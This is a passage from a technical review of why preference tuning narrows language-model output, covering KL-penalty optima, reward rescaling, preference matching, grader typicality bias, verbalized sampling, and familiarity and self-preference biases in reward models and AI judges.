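So something besides the penalty has to increase the ratio. Shadow's reward might be higher than it deserves, for instance because graders have a typicality bias. At β = 0.1, an undeserved lead of 0.1 points, equivalent to graders preferring Shadow in 52.5 per cent of comparisons, turns 100 to 1 into 272 to 1. Training might also stop before the optimum, after reinforcing Shadow more often because the model sampled it more often. Or the imbalance might grow after training, when developers generate text at a low temperature. For single-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, turning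 100 to 1 into 10,000 to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective has a single optimum, at which every response the reference model could produce keeps some probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few of the good responses available. The proof is correct, but that probability can be one in a billion, so a user who asks for ten cat names could still get Shadow ten times.

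*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the resulting pressure. If Shadow and Inkwell are equally good names, any mixture of them earns the same average reward. Without the penalty, the objective therefore doesn't determine which mixture training ends with, and nothing corrects an early drift towards one name. The penalty pulls the mixture back towards 100 to 1, but only weakly when β is small.

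### Why common settings lead to collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that a model can lose most of its variety even if training works perfectly. They call an optimum diverse if all high-reward responses have high probability, and they show two common ways an optimum can fail to be diverse.

When β is small, slight differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, and two responses are equally likely under the reference model but differ by 0.1 in reward, the one with the higher reward is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely at the optimum. A reward model's scores are rarely accurate to 0.1, so small errors could determine which response gets nearly all the probability. This collapse need not favour frequent responses, since the errors may just as well favour a rare one.

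When two answers earn equal rewards, training collapses toward the one the reference model finds likelier, as with Shadow and Inkwell. The researchers trained small artificial models that choose among 100 tokens, and the models never came to prefer the less likely of two equally correct answers. They also tested the prediction that β determines which option is preferred when the rewards differ. In one example, a likely option had a reward of 0.75 and a less likely one had a reward of 1.0. Their reference log-probabilities were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the optimum should switch to the better option when β falls below 0.25 divided by 1.90, or about 0.13. The trained models preferred the likelier option at a β of 0.15 and the better one at 0.10.

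Some researchers have hoped to keep more variety by changing the penalty. The usual KL divergence averages over the tuned model's responses, whereas the "forward" version averages over the reference model's and is reputed to cover more of the possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues also derived the optimum for the forward version. Its formula is different, but two equally rewarded responses still keep the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that research on such training has focused too much on the usual KL divergence and overlooked alternatives that could prevent the loss of variety. Both could be right, because a different penalty might help a model during training even if it doesn't change the ratio between equally good answers at the optimum.

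An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, does change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding one with weight η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). If η equals β, the power is one half, and Shadow's advantage shrinks from 100:1 to 10:1. However, this setting also shrinks the advantage the reference model gives coherent text over nonsense in the same way, and makes reward differences count for half as much.

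### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. In each batch of sampled responses it picks the good one with the highest reference probability, $z$, as an anchor. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

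and responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. If Shadow is the anchor and β is 0.1, Inkwell gets 0.46 points more than Shadow, which is exactly the lead it needs to draw level. At the optimum all good responses are equally likely.

In the simplest test on a language model, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally if the format was right. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

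The failed runs don't quite match the theory, which says that 1 and 2 should keep their original ratio at the optimum. A run that ended with only 2s cannot have kept that ratio, and a run that ended with only 1s kept it only if the model almost never picked 2 before training. The collapse therefore probably came at least partly from how training proceeded, so the experiment is better evidence that MARA works than that the optimum explains the failures.

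The researchers also trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real users' requests with a learned reward model, and tested it on prompts that call for varied answers. A different reward model scored the results.

| Training method | Test reward | Distinct ideas in ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO, a standard algorithm | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| RLOO, a standard algorithm | 1.28 | 3.9 |
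| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.6 |

The standard error was about 0.1 for the rewards and 0.25 for the number of ideas, so the advantage of MARA with the usual penalty could be due to chance. The advantage of the forward version was clearer. A third measure, based on how much the responses differed in meaning, fell after every kind of training, including MARA. In a separate test on designing drug molecules, MARA usually found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method did with the same number of evaluations, but their structures were about equally varied.

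MARA can rescale only the responses that a model samples, so it doesn't help with a good answer that the model never samples. It also depends heavily on the threshold. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bizarre response above it, MARA gives that response a larger bonus the more improbable it is, which removes the protection that the reference model would have provided. That danger is small when the answer is checkable, such as 1 or 2.

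The reference ratio is also not always worth correcting. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* describes a method for reasoning tasks that filters out wrong answers and deliberately keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. A student who wants one correct proof loses nothing if the model usually gives the standard one. The imbalance matters more when someone wants ten different cat names or when the standard approach fails on a harder problem.

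### Should a model reproduce graders' proportions?

If 60 per cent of graders prefer the name Inkwell and 40 per cent prefer Shadow, one might want a model to suggest the two names in those proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference matching in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has since published the work, according to Penn DBEI, a University of Pennsylvania department.

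The standard objective reproduces graders' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives the two names the same probability. If the reference probabilities are equal but β is 0.1, a 60–40 preference becomes a 98–2 split in the tuned model's output. If β is 1 but the reference model makes Shadow 100 times as likely as Inkwell, Shadow is still 67 times as likely after tuning, even though most graders prefer Inkwell. Xiao and colleagues call extreme cases "preference collapse", in which the tuned model almost never gives a response that a substantial minority prefers. A perfect reward model would not fix the distortion, because it comes from the objective.

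To see how unevenly reference models distribute probability, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of their combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible, because longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods. But there are far more possible long responses than short ones, so long responses as a group may still be common. The comparison therefore shows a huge imbalance between particular texts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model neglects a minority's opinion, which it could express in many wordings.

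Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that training maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r}$ and does not depend on the reference model. They proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is the only such term that produces preference matching.

In practice, preference matching produced nonsense. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity of about 7 after standard tuning and 2,344 after preference matching. A perplexity of 7 means that the model gives the tokens of a text an average probability of about one seventh. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that has never seen them won't reliably score them low enough. The reference probabilities that hold Inkwell back also keep a model from writing gibberish.

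Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back as a filter, applying the entropy term to responses whose reference probability is above a cutoff and a KL penalty to the rest. On pairs of responses, this reduced the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, though that divergence is close to what the method is trained to reduce. In the Llama comparison, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to make responses more varied. They report no human judgements of whether the responses were better.

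Preference matching makes sense for some requests. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80. A model that always names the majority's choice would be misleading if the chain used its answers to simulate customers. They limit preference matching to questions that depend on personal opinion and have no single correct answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives a case where matching would be wrong: if half of people believe a misconception, a model should not assert it half the time.

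Even on matters of taste, a 60–40 split may not mean that 40 per cent of people want the less popular response, because some graders misread or choose carelessly. A model that matches their proportions reproduces their mistakes. If InstructGPT's labelers picked the generally favoured response 84 per cent of the time, a model that matched them would give the other response 16 per cent of the time, even where it was worse.

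Matching also depends on how many alternatives there are. Suppose one response is three points better than each of 1,000 mediocre ones. Graders would prefer it to any of them about 95 per cent of the time. But each mediocre response has $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, times the weight of the best one, so together they have about 50 times its weight. A model that matches preferences exactly would therefore give the best response only about 2 per cent of the time. An opinion with ten equally good wordings would likewise appear ten times as often as one with a single wording, even if graders liked both opinions equally.

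If a user wants to know what people think, a single response that describes the split in opinion is more useful than one opinion sampled from it. If a user wants a cat name, the model could offer both.

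## Do human graders prefer familiar text?

In the cat-name example, an undeserved lead of 0.1 points turned Shadow's 100 to 1 advantage over Inkwell into 272 to 1. Human graders could give Shadow such a lead without meaning to, if people tend to like things that resemble what they have seen before.

### What the psychology predicts

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing else about them. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of two decades of such experiments confirmed the effect, but found that it was strongest when people saw things briefly and weakened after many repetitions.

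A related idea is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that people partly mistake this ease for a merit of the thing itself, so an easily read sentence seems truer and an easily recognised picture seems more beautiful. The effect shrinks when people can attribute the ease to an irrelevant cause.

Grading differs from these experiments in two important ways. Zajonc repeated identical items, whereas a grader rarely sees the same response twice and can recognise only phrases and structure from earlier ones. Graders also have instructions and a user's question to judge by, while Zajonc's participants had almost nothing except familiarity.

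In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew on both effects when they proposed that human graders have a typicality bias. They also cited research on schemas, the expectations people have about a kind of thing. But one of the studies they cited, by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout (1989), found that people preferred new products that departed moderately from expectations to ones that were entirely expected or very strange. The psychology therefore doesn't imply that graders will always prefer the most familiar response.

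### Estimating the bias

*Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models the score behind a grader's choices as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \epsilon(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the response's true usefulness. Its log-likelihood under a base model is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model has learned from a vast amount of text which patterns are common. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when graders compare two responses to the same prompt. A positive α means graders have a typicality bias.

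To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that used the difference in average log-likelihood per token to predict which response in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. This is an equal-quality test that uses equal correctness as a proxy for equal quality. They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

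| Base model | Pairs | α | Rise in win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 29 points |

The last column shows how a response's probability of winning changes as it goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. In the first row, it rises from about 41 to 59 per cent, whereas with an unbiased grader it would be 50 per cent in both cases. The standard errors on α were 0.05 to 0.07, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

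Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the likelier one under a base model. Across five base models, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and larger models tended to give higher rates. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer fit because the comparison didn't control for quality. If better responses are likelier on average, a grader with no bias towards familiar text would also choose the likelier response more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a bias of human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and another mixes different kinds of labels.

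### How far the bias would sharpen a model

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Zhang and colleagues put their formula for $r$ into this expression. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

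If two responses are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and the new ratio of their probabilities is the old ratio raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and Shadow's lead over Inkwell would grow from 100:1 to about 25 trillion:1.

But the two halves of this calculation use different units. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the *average* log-likelihood per token, while the formula multiplies α by the log-likelihood of the *whole* response. Their derivation doesn't convert between the two. For responses of $N$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $N$, so the exponent should be

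$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{N\beta}$$

This correction is not in *Verbalized Sampling*, but it follows from the paper's own definitions. With α at 0.57, it gives these exponents:

| Response length | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.9 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |

The paper's other figures confirm that 6.7 cannot be right for long responses. Its odds ratios imply that one standard deviation is about 0.6 nats per token, or about 120 nats over a 200-token response. If each nat added 0.57 points, the likelier response would lead by about 70 points and graders would almost never choose the other one, but they chose it about 41 per cent of the time. The large exponents apply only to very short answers. Even there, the estimate comes from ordinary assistant responses, so applying it to a one-word answer such as a cat's name is a guess.

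Users can see a large change in output even when the exponent is only 1.03. Suppose half of a reference model's 200-token stories about a bear take place in a forest and half in a city. The two kinds are equally good, but the forest stories are 0.3 nats per token more predictable, which is about half a standard deviation in HelpSteer. At an α of 0.57, graders score the forest stories 0.17 points higher. With β at 0.1, this makes forest stories as a group about 5.5 times as likely as city stories, so their share rises from 50 to 85 per cent. The exponent stays close to 1 because this shift is small compared with the already huge difference in probability between individual forest and city stories.

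The formula also assumes that the base model and the reference model are the same. Graders' sense of what is familiar may resemble the base model's probabilities, while the KL penalty usually keeps the preference-tuned model close to the fine-tuned model it started from. If the two models differ, a response's optimal probability is proportional to its probability under the fine-tuned model times its probability under the base model raised to the power of the bias term. When the two models rank two responses differently, the bias weakens the fine-tuned model's preference instead of sharpening it.

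### Is equally correct text equally good?

Two answers about sleep can make the same correct points, one in a plain order and the other with so many qualifications that it is hard to follow. The plain one is more helpful and probably has the higher likelihood per token. A grader who prefers it is judging well, yet the choice would count as typicality bias in the HelpSteer fit. HelpSteer includes separate ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs only on correctness.

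Carefully written text does seem to be more predictable. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined datasets for training search engines, in which annotators mark the passages that answer a query. In every dataset that allowed the comparison, the marked passages were more predictable than the others. The paper's explanation is that the marked passages often come from edited, high-quality sources, while the rest are more mixed and less polished.

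Length could also raise the estimate of α. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict because more text precedes them, so long responses often have a higher average likelihood per token. The HelpSteer fit has no term for length, so if raters also find longer responses more helpful, some of that preference will be attributed to familiarity. Nik Khah and Bahreini saw an extreme case of the length effect when they scored stories without the prompt. A one-word story, "Silence", looked very unpredictable at 6.2 nats per token because the model had no context for it. Including the prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove the advantage of longer text.

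The estimate could also be too low, because the correctness ratings came from people too. If raters more readily believe familiar statements, as research on fluency suggests, some familiar answers got higher correctness ratings than they deserved. Matching on correctness would then pair them with unfamiliar answers that were better, which would hide part of the bias.

When raters judge text across a wide range of likelihoods, they often prefer less predictable text. The crowdworkers in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* marked down the most probable text, and the highly rated stories and summaries collected by Meister and colleagues were not the most probable ones. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result from 300 human ratings on a five-point scale. Text from beam search, which looks for a very high total probability, averaged 2.00, while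 human writing averaged 3.26. These results show that a single α cannot describe graders over the whole range, because with a positive α and nothing else to separate the responses, the formula predicts that the most probable text will always win. The results are still consistent with a typicality bias at equal quality, since the most probable text is often repetitive and deserves low marks.

A single α may not describe every grader. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when readers' agreement on creative writing is near chance, the majority's choice depends heavily on which readers took part. An average α of 0.57 could come from a mild bias in every grader, or from a mix of graders who strongly prefer conventional answers and others who prefer surprising ones.

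A better test would give graders two wordings of the same answer that other readers had already rated as equally clear. Such pairs are hard to make. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make equally good stories that differed in predictability, many of the less predictable ones were incoherent. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that graders favour likelier text among equally correct answers, but without such a test we don't know how much of that preference is for familiarity itself and how much is for clarity or length.

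### How much lost variety can the bias explain?

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but their measurements suggest that much of the loss happens before preference tuning. They had versions of Tülu 3 70B from different training stages write poems, and scored each set by how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With an ordinary request for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. About 70 per cent of the total drop therefore came before any preference training, although each stage cut the score roughly in half. Most of Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o, so the drop during DPO is not direct evidence about human graders.

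*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the same loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after every training stage. It reports the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
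|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, which may be why it lost so much variety at the first stage. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model but then trained on examples from more sources, and it regained some of that variety. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, but Instruct had more left before that stage. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93 per cent of their variety on average.

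Some of the lost variety was variety in mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. Fine-tuning data and the removal of errors therefore explain a good part of the loss, and a bias in human labels could explain at most some of the rest.

### Asking for several answers at once

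Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. If asked for a list, it gives a list of different jokes, and if asked for jokes with probabilities, it should give something close to the range of jokes the base model learned. A user can ask for more unusual answers by requiring every probability to be below a threshold such as 10 per cent.

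In one of their tests, they asked the model for stories that begin "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary request, it kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also found them more varied. Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain on jokes, but on poems and stories most of the gain came only when the request also asked for probabilities.

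| Task | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

These ratings measured only variety. An AI judge scored the quality of the writing, and Zhang and colleagues report that both kinds of list lowered its scores somewhat, but less for larger models.

After DPO, Tülu 3 produced 23.8 per cent of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and 66.8 per cent with verbalized sampling, so the new prompt recovered a little over half of the variety lost after training. A prompt cannot restore something the model no longer contains, so the tuned model must still have been capable of at least this much variety, even though it rarely wrote the unusual poems when simply asked for a poem.

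It is less certain that the recovered distribution is the base model's own. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, whereas ordinary requests repeatedly produced California and Texas. But the model may have learned which states people mention most and be reporting that as a fact.

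A capable model can also produce variety by following instructions. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models list options for each decision in a task, such as a story's setting, and used an external random number generator to choose among them. The responses stayed varied even when the model always picked its most likely next token. Stronger models gave more varied responses, although their own token choices were less random. The models had retained knowledge of the alternatives, even if they would almost never have chosen them unprompted.

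Prompting doesn't recover everything. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that replaces some of a model's tuned layers with the pretrained ones. In three model families, this increased the number of correct answers even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. But their evidence is that switching off the models' written reasoning restored almost no variety, and that is a very different change from asking for several answers.

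### Do the probabilities matter?

If the theory behind verbalized sampling is right, asking for probabilities should give better results than asking for a plain list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this by asking models for all the answers they could think of, with or without a probability for each. Their measure, coverage, adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the best possible total. These are the results for 50 answers:

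| Model and questions | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, questions with a fixed set of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, questions with a fixed set of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended questions | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended questions | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Adding probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in the other three. Another test used the original wording from *Verbalized Sampling*, changed to ask for all possible answers instead of five. There, adding probabilities raised Llama's coverage of the fixed-answer questions from 72.0 to 79.2 per cent and made almost no difference elsewhere. All these scores were lower than those from the simple list prompt.

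Geng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Asking for a plain list of answers often beat every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling, even though they counted only responses of nearly normal quality or better. They suspect that earlier comparisons underrated lists because researchers had not tuned the number of answers per list and had stopped at 8 to 32 responses per prompt, while their own comparisons went up to 512.

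More variety can also mean worse answers. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested verbalized sampling with instructions to choose unusual responses. An AI judge scored GPT-5.4's responses at 85.2, compared with 89.7 for ordinary requests, and GPT-5-nano's at 83.2, compared with 90.6. The judge may have undervalued unusual writing. But Liu and colleagues also found that when models gave plain lists of answers, the answers got worse on average further down the list.

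In the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected, asking for probabilities did add variety to poems and stories. But the later comparisons suggest that the benefit comes mainly from asking for several answers in one response, where the model can use its earlier answers to avoid repeating them. That would help whether the narrowing came from biased graders, uniform fine-tuning examples or a small β. The success of verbalized sampling is therefore good evidence that tuned models keep much of their variety, but it does little to establish whether human graders' preference for familiar text suppressed it.

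## Do reward models and AI judges prefer familiar text?

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the responses. Many projects also get their comparison labels from an AI judge, a language model instructed to pick the better of two responses. Reward models and AI judges both start out as models trained to predict text, so they could favour familiar text even if the people they stand in for did not.

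### What a grader keeps from its base model

A reward model is a language model with a new final layer. That layer scores a response using an internal representation that pretraining shaped for predicting the next token, so the representation probably carries information about how expected each word was. The new layer can use this information, and training will encourage it to if the preferred responses in the training data tend to be the more expected ones, for instance because garbled responses usually lose.

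An AI judge often has no new layer. Researchers show it two responses labelled A and B and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as the next token. This procedure does not separate how good a response is from how predictable it was.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested for such leakage using single-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. They repeated this for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, then tested whether a word's frequency in written and spoken English predicted its score.

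| Question | Models that scored frequent words higher | The same, after adjusting for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The adjustment matters because positive words are more common in English, and "love" is a better answer than "ransomware" to the first two questions. After the adjustment, eight models no longer showed a clear effect when asked about the best thing ever. The question about the worst thing ever is a harder test of the frequency effect because common positive words are bad answers to it, and the effect still appeared there.

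These figures count the models with a statistically detectable slope and don't measure how many points a common word gains. Frequency can't have much effect at the top of the rankings, because one Gemma-based model ranked "felicity" second and scored "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "Wonder".

It is also hard to generalize from one-word answers. A word can be common in English but unlikely as an answer, as "the" is. A common word may also deserve a slightly higher score because more readers know it. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but they didn't test the frequency effect on those.

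### The same comparisons, different values

The finished reward models also differed in which words they favoured, and the difference followed the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". On 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On 27 negative versions, such as the one about the worst thing ever, both differences were reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens included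 five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The language models showed the same split before they were turned into graders. On the positive questions, agency words ranked higher by probability in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, in both the instruction-trained and base versions.

Developers use different data, so comparing their finished reward models can't show where the gap comes from. The researchers trained their own reward models from the two language models, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Reward models based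 on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. Another team's pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000, but that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well.

The tuned model's probabilities depend on both the reference model and the reward, so if the reference model and the reward model descend from the same base model, the base model's bias towards "freedom" counts twice. Removing the reference model from the objective would still leave the bias from the reward.

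In these experiments, the reward models inherited one model's estimate of which answer is more usual. The results don't show that reward models prefer common words in general, because "freedom" and "love" are both common words and both reasonable answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for something similar in full-length responses. They ran five reward models on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and measured how likely each response was under each of ten language models. They then subtracted the typical figure for the other nine, which removes general predictability and leaves what is characteristic of one model's style. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Some correlations were negative, so the reward models penalised certain styles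 and rewarded others. The study did not adjust for quality, so a positive correlation could mean that the language model resembles better writers.

### Low perplexity and high marks

Research on AI judges usually measures familiarity by perplexity, which falls as the average likelihood per token rises. In early 2024, *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* reported that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated likely sentences and underrated unlikely ones, compared with human scores. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that AI judges preferred low-perplexity text when scoring summaries, and called this familiarity bias.

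The best-known version of the claim came from research on why AI judges favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. GPT-4 as judge agreed with the voters 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred a rival's.

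To look for a cause, the researchers sorted pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and human voters chose each response. They tested six open models, leaving out GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed. Four of the six favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text, since a model's own writing is easy for it to predict.

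Comparing judges with human voters at the same perplexity difference is a sensible but imperfect way to control for quality. Voters disagree and sometimes click carelessly, which pulls their choices towards 50–50. A more consistent judge with the same taste would therefore look more biased than the voters.

Later work supports the finding that AI judges prefer familiar text, but not the idea that this explains all their other preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The judge also tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones when the perplexity difference was the same.

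If low perplexity caused self-preference, the bias should disappear among outputs that are similarly easy for the judge to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) checked this in the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. The self-preference ratio, which equals 1 when there is no bias, was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Perplexity could therefore account for nearly all of the bias on health questions, but clearly not on programming tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges' scores for identical text changed when the researchers changed only the label stating who had written it, so the text's familiarity can't explain the change.

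Some apparent self-preference may occur because the judge can't answer the question and would vote for a wrong response whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (ICML 2026) compared judges' votes for their own responses with their votes for other models' responses when the judges couldn't answer the question. Only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

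### Does a model's taste follow its writing?

These judges were all finished models, so their preference for predictable text could have come from preference tuning or been there from the start. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuning adds to it by comparing the training stages of two families of seven-billion-parameter models. OLMo-2 has a base model, a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version, a DPO version and a final version with added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral 7B and ends with DPO.

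Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of which was about the last phone call ever made. The base model of the other family then measured how surprising the stories were, in nats per token. Every version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers took the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", averaged them over both display orders, and estimated how the probability of choosing a story changed with its predictability, holding length fixed.

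| Version | Surprise of its stories | Slope as a judge | Intact story beats scrambled copy, "better" | Intact story beats scrambled copy, "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
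| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |
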